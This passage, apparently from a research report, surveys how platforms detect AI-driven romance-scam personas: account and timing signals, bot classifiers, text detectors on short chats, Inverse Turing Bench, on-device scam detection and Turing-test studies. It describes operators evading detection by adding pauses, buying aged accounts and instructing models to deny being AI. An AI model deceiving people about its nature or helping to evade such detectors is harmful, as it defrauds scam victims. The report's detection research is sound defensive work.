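A few confirmed accounts can lead to hundreds of others this way, which is one reason police tips are valuable. The method also finds scam compounds where people type every message by hand, because the workers share a building and often equipment. Some honest users look similar, including families with one tablet, students in a dormitory, internet café customers and people with second-hand phones.

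Once an account starts sending messages, the platform can count how many strangers it contacts, how soon after registration it does so, and whether it waits for answers. This catches the bulk messaging of romance-baiting's Hook stage, but recruiters and estate agents also write to many strangers. Someone telling all their contacts about a new number can look similar, although the recipients usually know one another. Facebook has been testing warnings about friend requests from accounts that have few mutual friends with the user or list a different country in their profile (Meta, 2026). An exchange student's account can also have both of these traits.

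Reply rates help separate spam from conversation, but only once an account has written to enough people. If honest users get an answer from half the strangers they write to, a sender with three answers to 1,000 messages stands out. With only six messages to strangers, though, about 11% of honest users would get at most one answer by chance. A charming AI persona may get more answers than most people do, so a low reply rate mainly identifies clumsy spam.

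The timing of an account's messages can reveal that software is sending them, and sometimes where the account is run from. The platform can measure how long an account takes to reply, how much that varies, and when it goes quiet each day. A single person cannot answer six people within the same ten seconds, so replies that fast suggest a program. If an account's profile places it in Texas but it goes quiet during the Cambodian night, a worker in Cambodia may well be running it. But night-shift nurses, travellers and shops with automatic replies show similar patterns. An operator can also build pauses into the software, so a normal daily rhythm is poor evidence that a person is typing.

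The platform can also study the graph of who messages whom. A standard measure is the *clustering coefficient*, the share of pairs among an account's contacts who message each other. If an account has k contacts and e pairs of them message each other, the coefficient is 2e ÷ (k(k − 1)). Five contacts form ten possible pairs, so if four of those pairs message each other, as some would in a family or a group of friends, the coefficient is 0.4. A persona's five romantic interests have never met, so its coefficient is zero.

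That difference is useful on a messenger, though therapists and people selling furniture also talk to many strangers who do not know each other. It is almost useless on a dating app, because nearly every user's matches are strangers to one another.

Blocks and reports add recipients' own judgement, though mostly about crude spam. An angry former partner can file a false report, and an organised group can file hundreds. Reports can also let a platform see some message text. For example, when a Messenger chat with a new contact may show the patterns of a common scam, Meta asks the user whether to share recent messages for an AI review.

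Platforms combine these signals, but the signals are rarely independent. Someone who has just moved abroad may set off five at once: a new number, a hostel's shared network, a foreign country in the profile, few mutual friends and activity at odd hours.

Operators can also avoid a suspicious history by stealing a real person's account. WhatsApp now warns users when a request to link a new device to their account looks suspicious. After a theft, the platform can look for a sudden change in behaviour, such as when an account that has written to relatives for six years messages dozens of strangers in a week. A recently divorced person who has started dating might show a milder version of the same change.

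### What ban counts measure

Platforms publish far more about how many accounts they remove than about how well they choose them. WhatsApp removed 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres in the first half of 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *WhatsApp takes down 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centers*, 2025), or a little over a million a month. Meta says WhatsApp bans tens of millions of accounts a month, so those tied to scam centres were probably a tenth of the total or less.

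Many of the 6.8 million accounts WhatsApp disabled may never have contacted anyone. Dawn (2025) quotes Clair Deevy, a WhatsApp executive, saying that the company disabled them "before the criminal organizations that created them could use them". It is best to ban a scammer's account before it contacts anyone, but an account with no conversations has no persona, human or AI. Finding an operation the size of the April 2026 dating network, which had 4,700 personas, would have added less than 0.1% to WhatsApp's total.

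For 2025 as a whole, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Since then, the largest figures have come from joint operations with police:

- Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* reports that an operation in December 2025 removed 59,000 accounts, pages and groups, and that a larger one in March 2026 disabled more than 150,000 accounts and led to 21 arrests. CPO Magazine's *Meta and Law Enforcement Take Down 150,000 Scam Accounts* places the March accounts on Facebook and Instagram.
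- In June, as Asia News Network's *Meta, Royal Thai Police crack down on online scams* (2026) reported, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups, and Thai police arrested 63 people.
- In October, Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) announced an operation against West African networks with 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries. Meta's share came to more than 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups on Facebook and Instagram, according to NigerianEye's *Meta removes 3.7m accounts in crackdown on West African scam networks* (2026). Prokerala's *US-led scam crackdown removes 3.7 million social media accounts* (2026) adds that police made 28 arrests and identified 117 victims of human trafficking.

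The count grew more than 60-fold in ten months. Scamming surely did not grow that much, so most of the increase must come from wider coalitions, new regions and different ways of counting. Three weeks before the West African announcement, Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) gave the same number for work with another police force. EconoTimes' *Meta Removed 1.8 Million Suspected Sextortion Accounts in West Africa* (2026) reports a three-month total for Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire. Adding these totals together could count some accounts more than once.

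Even a perfectly consistent count would not show how many accounts the platform missed. A million bans could mean that a service caught 91% of 1.1 million fake accounts or 10% of 10 million. The same gap affects Meta's best-looking number, the 99.9% of fake Facebook accounts removed in the last quarter of 2025 that the company says it found before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only accounts Meta removed, so it would be the same even if Meta had missed as many fake accounts as it removed.

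Estimating how many fake accounts a platform has missed requires an independent check of the accounts that remain. Meta estimates that fakes made up 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth, while removals rose from 692 million accounts to 1.1 billion. The share of fakes grew despite the additional removals, perhaps because people were creating more of them. Someone who saw only the removal figures might have concluded that fakes were becoming less common.

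Meta has also begun to publish a figure for wrong removals. Its report on the first half of 2026 put "enforcement precision" at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that about one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta had earlier said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content. The two claims are compatible because the earlier figure is a share of everything people posted, while the error rate implied by the new report is a share of what Meta acted against. The precision figures cover enforcement of every kind, from nudity to fraud, so they don't measure how accurately Meta identifies fake people in private chats.

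None of the counts separates AI personas from other accounts. Meta describes AI-generated content as nearly standard across many of the threats it tracks, but that could mean only a generated profile photo or a translated greeting. When a platform bans an account for bulk messaging, it is acting on the account's behaviour and may never learn whether AI wrote the messages.

### Two decades of Twitter accounts

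Most academic work on automated accounts, which researchers call social bots, has used Twitter, now X, because its posts and profiles were public. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2026), a review first published in 2023, describes how the methods developed. Early detectors used simple rules to flag accounts that posted constantly, were very new, repeated themselves, or followed many people but had few followers. After operators learned to avoid these patterns, researchers trained classifiers on many features at once, and later used neural networks to find patterns in text, sequences of activity and follower networks.

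Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, recounts that Cresci and colleagues published one of the standard collections of accounts in 2017. It contained crude spambots, genuine users and a newer kind of spambot built to look human. Detectors that had worked on the crude spambots did much worse on the newer kind. Botometer, the field's best-known tool, combined evidence from profiles, text and networks. The other standard collections are TwiBot-20, which contains 229,573 users and about 33 million tweets, and TwiBot-22, which contains nearly a million labelled accounts and the connections between them. The bots in these collections mostly date from before operators had capable language models.

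### Two classifiers from 2026

Katyal asked how well a detector could identify bots without using what accounts wrote. He used 2,432 English-language Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018. Human reviewers had labelled 1,045 of them as bots. For each account, he computed 24 features that do not depend on the text of its posts, including its age, daily posting rate, numbers of followers and accounts followed, profile completeness, and the pattern of letters and digits in its name. Another 12 features described the account's biography and one sample post.

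Each classifier was trained on four fifths of the accounts and tested on the rest, five times, with a different fifth held out each time. The classifier that used only account features had an area under the ROC curve of 0.977, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. The one that used only text features scored 0.830, and the one that used both scored 0.981. In a separate test on 730 accounts, the account-features classifier wrongly flagged 3.4% of humans and missed 11.8% of bots.

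Katyal then altered the bots' posts to resemble human ones in their use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. The text classifier's score fell from 0.842 to 0.785. A harsher version of the test, which replaced the text features themselves with human values, lowered it to 0.466. The account classifier stayed at 0.981 because none of its features used the text, so the experiment shows how fragile the text features were but did not test the account features. Katyal did not use a language model to rewrite the posts.

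The more serious doubt is whether the humans in the collection represent ordinary users. About 46% had Twitter's verification badge, which in those years went mainly to well-known people, compared with 1% of the bots. The humans had gained an average of 741 followers a day, and the bots fewer than nine. The classifier must have partly learned to tell celebrities from everyone else. An ordinary person who opened an account last month to meet somebody would look more like Katyal's bots than like his humans.

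Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, worked on bots that do use language models. They tested their detector on two collections. Fox8-23 has 1,140 bots that posted AI-generated text on Twitter and 1,140 humans. BotSim-24 has 1,906 bots from a simulated bot network and 1,000 humans. The detector combines three kinds of information:

1. **Profile data** include the name, biography, creation date, follower counts and settings. GPT-2, an early language model, converts the written parts into numbers that the classifier can use.
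2. **Posting behaviour** becomes a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply. The program compresses the string as one would compress a computer file, and the amount it shrinks shows how repetitive the account is.
3. **Tweets** go through two existing detectors of AI-written text, and the program records each account's average, highest and lowest scores.

The full system correctly classified 98.5% of test accounts on Fox8-23 and 97.5% on BotSim-24, more than any of the 11 older methods Wang and colleagues ran for comparison. They also tested each kind of information alone.

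| Information available to the detector | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile data only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posting behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Tweets only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Profile data alone matched the whole system on one dataset and beat it on the other. On BotSim-24, behaviour alone was barely better than guessing, and another method, which flagged nearly every account, scored 50%.

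Profiles may have worked so well partly because of how the datasets were built. The humans in Fox8-23 come from four older collections, most of them from 2017 to 2019, while the bots come from a 2023 one. A classifier given each account's creation date and the Twitter settings of the time could score highly by identifying which collection an account came from. In BotSim-24, it could score highly by detecting how the simulation filled in profiles. Wang and colleagues did not test for this. The surest test would be to train the detector on one dataset and try it on the other, but they trained and tested within each.

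There is little other evidence about how well such detectors work across different datasets. One older detector in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored 96% on Fox8-23 and 63% on BotSim-24. Katyal ran his classifier on 100 accounts from TwiBot-20, and it rated 16 of them more likely than not to be bots. The highest scorers had long strings of digits in their names and almost no followers, as one might expect of bots. But the sample had no labels, so he could not calculate an error rate.

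Flags would also be less reliable on a real service. Wang and colleagues' results on Fox8-23 imply that about four of the 228 human accounts (1.8%) were wrongly flagged. At that rate, if 0.5% of accounts were automated, as in the earlier example, only about one flag in five would be correct.

### From public posts to private chats

Neither detector has had a trial on private messages, and much of the information they use has no good equivalent there.

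| Feature on Twitter | Nearest equivalent in private messaging | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Same | Stored or stolen accounts are old |
| Followers and accounts followed | Number of contacts, and who wrote first | A new dating profile has few of either |
| Mix of posts, reposts and replies | None | Nearly everything in a chat is a reply |
| Posts per day | Messages per day | Affectionate couples write constantly |
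| Biography and settings | Short profile, often just a name and photo | The operator can write an ordinary one |
| AI-text scores of posts | AI-text scores of messages | Encryption hides the text from the platform |

The labels are uncertain as well. Reviewers labelled the accounts in Katyal's study by looking at their profiles, and his classifier then predicted those labels from profile features. If reviewers tended to call new, half-empty accounts bots, the classifier would score well by agreeing with them, even if they were wrong. Katyal writes that there was no public, hand-labelled collection of confirmed bots driven by language models, whereas Wang and colleagues treat Fox8-23 as a collection of real bots of this kind. A dating app's own labels, which rest mostly on victims' complaints, are uncertain too.

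Random splits probably make both studies' scores too high. Suppose one operator ran 200 of the bots in a collection, all created in the same week with the same naming pattern. If a random 60% of the collection is used for training, the classifier is trained on about 120 of these bots and tested on some of the other 80. Its score then partly reflects how well it recognises an operator from its training data, whereas a real service needs it to catch new operators. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, notes a similar contrast between detectors with more than 98% accuracy in controlled tests and reports that up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection.

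A persona's account activity makes it even harder to detect. Public bots usually need an audience, so they post, repost and follow heavily. The average persona in the April network was no busier than an enthusiastic dater. Katyal's classifier was weakest on the quarter of accounts with the fewest posts, scoring 0.957 against 0.996 on its best quarter. Even the least active accounts had public follower counts it could use.

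Signals about how an operator obtains and controls accounts should transfer better than signals about how each account behaves. An operator who makes personas slow and sociable still needs just as many accounts. To run 4,700 personas on somebody else's dating app, an operator would have to register or buy 4,700 accounts and log in to all of them from somewhere. Buying old accounts defeats a check on account age, but accounts from one stockpile may still share traces of how they were made.

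These links show who controls the accounts but not whether software writes the messages. A compound of trafficked workers, a fully automated persona network and a marketing agency with 50 client accounts could all form similar clusters. Finding a cluster may be enough for a platform to start a fraud investigation, but a platform that has to tell users whether they are talking to an AI needs other evidence.

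A messaging company could test behavioural detection on its own records. It could train a detector on operations it found before a certain date and test it on those it found afterwards, keeping all accounts from the same operation on one side of the split. It could then report the share of automated accounts caught at a fixed false positive rate, with separate results for accounts that wrote to fewer than ten people. This would give a much better idea of performance than the Twitter studies can. The test would still leave out operations the company never found, which probably include a disproportionate share of slow, careful ones.

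## Detecting AI writing in a conversation

Account records can show that one operator controls 200 profiles, but they seldom show whether a person or a model wrote the messages. The evidence for that is mostly in the text. Most text detectors target essays, articles and reviews, and they lose much of their accuracy on short chat messages.

### How text detectors work

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and choosing among the more likely ones. A similar model therefore tends to give the resulting tokens high probabilities. A *statistical detector* uses word probabilities or learned text patterns to judge whether a model wrote a text. The simplest kind averages the log probability of the tokens and flags any text that scores above a threshold, so it also flags people who write in a plain, predictable way.

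Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, improved on this by comparing each text with slightly reworded copies of itself. They reasoned that a model's text sits near a local peak of probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely. A small change to a human's text may raise the probability or lower it. The method has three steps:

1. A second model blanks out random two-word stretches, covering about 15% of the words, and fills the gaps with its own words. It makes 100 copies this way.
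2. The model suspected of writing the text computes the log probability of the original and of each copy.
3. The program subtracts the copies' average from the original's value and divides by the spread among the copies. A large positive result suggests that the suspected model wrote the text.

On fake news articles written by GPT-NeoX, an openly available model, DetectGPT had an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind. In that test, though, the detector could use the model that wrote the articles. A dating app does not know which model an operator uses and has to score messages with a substitute. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) needs less computation because it does without the reworded copies that DetectGPT compares each text with. Binoculars reduces the dependence on the right model by comparing how surprising a text is to two related models.

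Other statistical detectors are trained classifiers, neural networks that learn to tell human from AI writing using texts whose origin is known. The best-known commercial example is GPTZero, which company staff describe in *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Its training collection holds about 28 million documents, and it sorts texts into human, AI and mixed. In the company's own tests on five kinds of text, including essays and product reviews, it caught at least 97% of AI texts while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of human ones. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 42% of the AI essays and about 1% of the AI product reviews. The company ran Binoculars with models from 2023 on text from much newer ones, and the results show how poorly a detector can perform when its substitute models are outdated.

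Only about 32,000 of GPTZero's 28 million training documents are conversations, and all of them are labeled as AI. A classifier trained this way might learn to treat a conversational format as a sign of AI, which would be a serious flaw in a tool for private messages.

An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to decide whether a speaker is human or AI. It needs no special training and can use the meaning of the conversation as evidence, for example when a persona gives two different home towns. It can also explain its verdict, though the stated reason may not be the real one.

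### Why chat is harder than an essay

A chat message is often only ten tokens long, or seven or eight English words. When a statistical detector averages over so few tokens, one odd word can change its score greatly. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured this effect on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, and on matching AI text from two openly available models. The table gives their results for Binoculars, the best of the three detectors they tried. For the middle column, they set a separate threshold for each length so that the detector would flag about 5% of human passages. For the last column, they set one threshold on 200-token passages and used it for every length.

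| Length of passage | AI passages caught, with a threshold for that length | Human passages wrongly flagged, with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 tokens | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| 50 tokens | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 tokens | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 tokens | 59.1% | 6.8% |

A company that tested Binoculars on long passages and then ran it on chat messages could therefore wrongly flag more than a quarter of them. Janga and Zhan give a formula for this drift. If a threshold wrongly flags a share α of human texts at length n₀, then at length n it flags

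1 − Φ(z √(n ÷ n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a share α of a normal distribution exceeds. With α at 5%, going from 200 tokens to 10 gives 36%, somewhat more than the 29% they measured. The formula assumes that human text has the same average score at every length. That is true of Binoculars but not of the simple log-probability detector, whose long-text threshold flagged only 1% of ten-token human passages. That detector had the opposite problem. Even with a threshold set for ten tokens, it caught 3.7% of AI passages, fewer than the 5% of human passages it was allowed to flag.

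A better threshold cannot make detectors reliable on short messages, because the amount of text a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between average human and AI scores. If newer models halve the gap, the detector needs four times as much text. Janga and Zhan estimate that the log-probability detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI text at a 5% false positive rate. They propose that detectors give no verdict when a text is too short. When they required detectors to catch 80% of AI text, all three detectors gave no verdict at any length up to 200 tokens.

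Two other studies also suggest that detectors are less reliable on short texts. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that all the detectors it tested performed worse as the researchers cut essays from about 300 words to 50. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the most common length of the human texts that a detector wrongly flagged was 34 words.

A detector's accuracy depends on the kind of writing as well as its length. At 50 tokens, a single log-probability threshold wrongly flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of human news passages. Private chat, with its abbreviations, missing punctuation and in-jokes, differs more from Wikipedia and news than they differ from each other, so a detector would need a threshold set on private chats, which few researchers can obtain.

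A conversation also has two writers, and the detector has to judge only one of them. It can't ignore the other, whose questions shape the answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, tested detectors on hotel and travel bookings in which a model played the customer. They used the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of machine-written text caught and is 1 for a perfect detector. Two ready-made classifiers scored between 0.35 and 0.58. Of the five detectors the researchers trained on the same kind of booking chat, three scored 0.97 or more and the other two between 0.60 and 0.79. When they reset the threshold of another detector, Binoculars, for the hotel chats, its score on those chats rose from 0.54 to 0.83.

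This suggests that a platform should train a detector on its own conversations, but the detector may then fail on anything unfamiliar. *SPADE* (Li, Han and Yuan, 2025) used GPT-3.5 and a Llama model to produce AI customers for hotel bookings in several ways. A classifier trained on dialogues that a model had written in one go scored 0.91 on dialogues between two models, but 0.59 on human dialogues that a model had reworded. Of the three kinds of dialogue, the reworded ones are closest to what a worker would produce by polishing drafts with a chatbot.

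Li and colleagues also measured how well a detector works after only a few messages. On the dialogues between two models, their best classifier scored 0.91 after one customer message and 0.98 after four. On the reworded dialogues, its score rose from 0.61 to 0.88. These results are encouraging for a dating app that sees only the first two days of a conversation, but they may not carry over, because hotel booking is a narrow task with a limited vocabulary and GPT-3.5 was already an old model.

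Some differences between human and AI writing show up only across a whole conversation. *Semantic Delta* (2026) found that language models keep to a narrower set of topics than people do in open-ended dialogue. A detector could measure this without looking at word choice. But a scam worker following a script also keeps returning to the same topics, so a narrow range of topics may indicate a scripted person as much as a model.

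### Adding up an account's messages

A detector that is unreliable on one message can do much better on 20 from the same account. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues demonstrated this on public posts. They took real discussions from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages and had two models imitate particular users, guided by each user's past messages. They then trained classifiers on the real and imitated messages.

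On new messages from the same collection, their best classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 for messages under 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150. Ready-made detectors did much worse, with Binoculars scoring 0.67 on messages of all lengths. The trained classifiers also did worse on Fox8-23, the collection of AI-driven Twitter bots that Wang and colleagues had used, where no classifier scored above 0.73 on single posts.

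Averaging the scores of all an account's posts raised one classifier's performance from 0.72 to 0.99 on Fox8-23, and 20 posts per account were enough to reach about 0.97. The errors on individual posts must have partly cancelled out. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that Fox8-23 contains relatively easy cases, because its bots had openly revealed themselves and used older models. They also found that imitations by the larger of their two models were harder to detect, and they advise against using their classifiers for automatic bans.

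A service that can read messages could pool a persona's conversations with five or six people, which would give it far more text than any one recipient has. Averaging across those messages works best when a model wrote all of them. In a hybrid account, where a worker types some replies and taps to send model-written ones, the human messages bring the average closer to that of ordinary human text. GPTZero has a category for human text that a model has polished. In the company's own test, it recognised about 90% of 4,631 such texts, but those were documents, and a chat reply contains far less text.

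### Inverse Turing Bench

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether detectors and language models can tell humans from AI in one-to-one conversations. Its 557 pairs of transcripts come from an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in which 284 people took part in a version of the Turing test. In each five-minute round, a questioner chatted with two unseen partners, one human and one AI, and then judged which was human. The detectors and models had to make the same choice from the transcripts. Guessing would be right half the time.

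GPTZero did best, choosing correctly in 89.4% of pairs when it saw only the partners' messages and in about 86% when it also saw the questioner's. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9% and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%. Smaller and older models did at best slightly better than chance. DetectGPT, run with a small openly available model as a substitute, got 46.3%. The questioners in the original experiment were right 54.6% of the time.

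In nearly half the pairs, the AI had instructions to play a quiet, laid-back young person interested in internet culture. The table shows how much this persona affected the LLM judges and the people.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human questioners | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

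People who faced an AI with a persona picked it as the human more often than not. GPTZero's accuracy held steady, presumably because the persona instructions changed the messages' personality and tone more than the statistical patterns the detector relies on. The persona column is the relevant one for fake dating profiles, since every such account plays a character.

GPTZero was right in only 59% of the 61 pairs that included Eliza, a program from the 1960s that uses simple rules to turn a person's statements into questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right in all of them. Few operators would use Eliza now, but this result shows that GPTZero detects the style of the language models in its training data and can miss software that writes differently. Adam and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness on early language models such as GPT-2. Hager and colleagues describe GPTZero as a tool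 based on token probabilities, but its makers describe it as a trained classifier, which fits the Eliza result better.

The LLM judges and GPTZero fail on different conversations, so combining them might work better than either alone. Hager and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

Researchers found no simple relationship between conversation length and detection accuracy. This seems to contradict the studies of short text, but the longer conversations also differed in which AI was speaking and whether it had a persona, and few conversations were very long.

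The benchmark differs from a private chat with a stranger. The best judges are newer than the AI partners, which were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and a Llama model, and may have seen text from them in training. Operators can now use newer models that the judges have not seen. The questioners were trying to expose the AI, so the transcripts probably contain more revealing answers than an unsuspecting person would get. The benchmark also used only one persona, and its conversations lasted five minutes, far shorter than a two-month romance.

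### Choosing between two chats and judging one

Picking the AI out of a pair is easier than judging a single conversation, which is all a person has when they wonder about a new match. In the paired format, the judge knows that exactly one partner is an AI and only has to decide which seems more like one. Suppose a detector gives a terse human a 60% chance of being an AI and the actual AI 70%. It would choose correctly between the two, but if it judged the human alone and flagged everyone above 50%, it would wrongly flag the human.

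Hager and colleagues also ran GPTZero on single conversations, and its accuracy fell to 77.4%. They don't report how many of the errors were missed AIs and how many were wrongly flagged humans. If GPTZero erred equally often on AIs and humans, it would flag 77.4% of AIs and 22.6% of humans. Among 1,000 conversations on a service where 0.5% involve an automated account, it would flag about four of the five automated ones and about 225 human ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

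The errors may well lean the other way, because the company tunes GPTZero to avoid false accusations. If all the errors were missed AIs, GPTZero would catch about 55% of AIs and never flag a human. The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, and the difference matters a great deal to a platform. A detector that caught 55% of AIs would need a false positive rate below about 0.8% to reach the 25% precision that the earlier example required for a warning. At that rate, it would wrongly flag four or five of the benchmark's 557 human conversations, too few to measure the rate with any confidence.

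### Detecting fraud instead of AI

Even a perfect AI detector would miss a trafficked worker who types scam messages by hand, and it would flag an honest dater who uses a chatbot. A scam detector can work whether a person or a program is writing, because it looks for attempts to get a payment or a password, or to move the recipient to an investment site.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *AI-in-the-Loop*, published in the 2026 volume of *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, designed one to run on the recipient's phone. It works while the conversation is going on:

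1. A model gives each message from the stranger a scam score.
2. The program combines the scores, either by adding them up or by taking a moving average that gives recent messages more weight.
3. It adds a further score for the whole conversation, including the recipient's side.
4. If the total passes a threshold, the program warns the recipient. With the recipient's consent, an AI can take over the conversation to waste the scammer's time.

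If the second step uses a plain sum, every message can add a little to the total, so a long, honest conversation between friends may cross a fixed threshold because of its length alone. The moving average avoids this, and it also works well for detecting scammers who start gently and escalate.

Hossain and colleagues tested several classifiers on four collections of dialogues. The best, a small neural network that reads a conversation in order, wrongly flagged at most 0.33% of honest conversations and missed at most 0.13% of scams. Safety models that developers normally use to moderate chatbots did worse, even after further training. One wrongly flagged 70% to 95% of honest conversations, depending on the collection. If scams made up 0.5% of conversations, about 60% of the small network's flags would be correct at its worst error rates, a much higher share than the AI-writing detectors seem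 likely to achieve.

These results probably overstate the detector's performance, because language models generated all four collections and real scammers are messier than generated ones. The honest conversations were AI-written too, so the classifier must have been picking up something other than AI authorship. The scams were mainly fake refunds, prizes, technical support and threats about social security numbers, in conversations averaging 10 to 14 turns. None was a romance scam in which money came up only after weeks. The honest examples also included wrong-number calls. Romance-baiting often begins with a "wrong number" text, so a detector trained on this material might treat one of the most common openings as a sign that the conversation is honest.

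Tan, See and Kok (2025) included romance and investment scams in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*. They trained a model to imitate scammers, using 902 mostly AI-generated conversations. During a chat, the model privately shows the user a scam score and what a scammer would probably write next. If the stranger then writes something very similar, the user has a concrete reason for suspicion. They found that this helped people identify scams, especially fake job offers. It could also help in a romance, where nothing in the chat is criminal yet, by showing the user where the conversation may be heading.

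### Reading messages beside end-to-end encryption

Once the recipient's phone has decrypted a message, software on the phone can read it without the messaging company seeing anything. A scam detector can therefore work on an encrypted service without weakening the encryption. How much privacy the user loses depends on what data leaves the phone afterwards.

| Design | What leaves the phone | Main privacy cost |
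|---|---|---|
| The phone checks messages and warns only its owner | Nothing | Software reads private chats, including the words of someone who did not agree to it |
| Federated learning | Changes to the detector's internal weights | An attacker may be able to reconstruct some messages from the changes |
| The owner sends messages for review | The messages themselves | The company reads both sides of that part of the chat |

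Google announced in March 2025 that its Messages app for Android would use a model on the phone to check conversations for scam patterns, the first design in the table. Meta's Messenger warning for chats with new contacts uses the third design when the user agrees to share recent messages.

Federated learning can keep improving a detector on private conversations without collecting them. A server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own chats and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes, giving more influence to phones with more examples, and sends out the improved model for another round. These changes can sometimes reveal the training data, so Hossain and colleagues add random noise to them. The noise limits how much anyone can learn about one person's messages, but too much of it makes the model worse.

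The tests ran for up to 30 rounds, and the measure of leaked personal information stayed at or below 0.0085. That measure and the other highlighted federated results concern the AI that replies to scammers, so they are weak evidence about how well a detector would learn through federated training.

A detector also needs labels showing which conversations were scams. Most phones will have no scam conversations, and a person in the second month of a fake romance would label the conversation as genuine. The correct label might become available only months later, if the owner reports the scam and still has the chat.

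Detecting AI writing on an encrypted service is even harder. GPTZero and the strongest LLM judges run on company servers, so using them would mean sending private messages to those servers. Trokhymovych and colleagues have released a classifier small enough that a modern phone could probably run it, though they trained it on public posts. A phone can check 200 messages from one persona, but it can't compare them with what the same persona wrote to other people.

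The main privacy objection to on-device reading is that whoever updates the detector controls what it looks for, and a later version could send alerts to the company or a government without any change to the encryption. A detector that warns only the phone's owner avoids most of this risk but depends on the owner to act. Tan and colleagues found that the people most at risk from scams were often the least receptive to an AI's help.

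## How well people can tell, and which questions help

Most people who chat with a stranger get no warning from software and have to judge from the conversation whether the account is automated. Researchers have measured how well people do this in two kinds of experiment. In one, participants know an AI is present and try to expose it, and in the other, they believe they are talking to people, as dating app users usually do.

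### Searching for the AI, with a human to compare

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first posted in 2025) describes the experiment that supplied the transcripts for Inverse Turing Bench. Of the participants, 126 were psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played four rounds as the questioner, who had to pick the human out of two chat partners, and four as the human partner.

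The table shows how often questioners chose the AI instead. A rate of 50% means they could not tell the two apart. The persona was the quiet young internet enthusiast described earlier. The last column comes from a later experiment with 205 new Prolific participants.

| AI partner | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
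| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| Eliza | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, questioners judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people it was paired with. Jones and Bergen explain that questioners compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and AIs write, and an AI can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does. Some questioners chose Eliza, a 1960s program, because they did not expect an AI to be sarcastic or rude. The same kind of comparison can lead people to mistake an honest dater for a bot if the dater's messages sound like one.

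The students were better than the Prolific group at telling every AI from a person, possibly because they could ask about campus life. Even so, they usually picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human over a fellow student.

In the 15-minute experiment, partners exchanged nearly three times as many messages, but questioners still did no better than chance against the two language models. Llama's score fell from 65% to 56% with the same persona, but random variation could easily explain the drop. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, but both the model and the time limit changed, so we can't tell which mattered.

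Jones and Bergen also classified what the questioners did. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, probably because models have trained on so much writing about love and everyday life. This is a problem for daters, because people normally talk about these things when getting to know each other.

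Questioners were most often right when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few people tried either, and those who did may simply have been better questioners. A partner who didn't know something any AI should know was often the human. In 19% of games the questioner asked outright whether the partner was human, but an operator can instruct a model to deny being an AI, as the April network's studio did.

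### When nobody mentions AI

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into three-member text chats to work on tasks such as creative writing and ethical dilemmas. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents. The researchers did not disclose this, and they waited until after the task to ask participants whether each teammate was a human or an AI.

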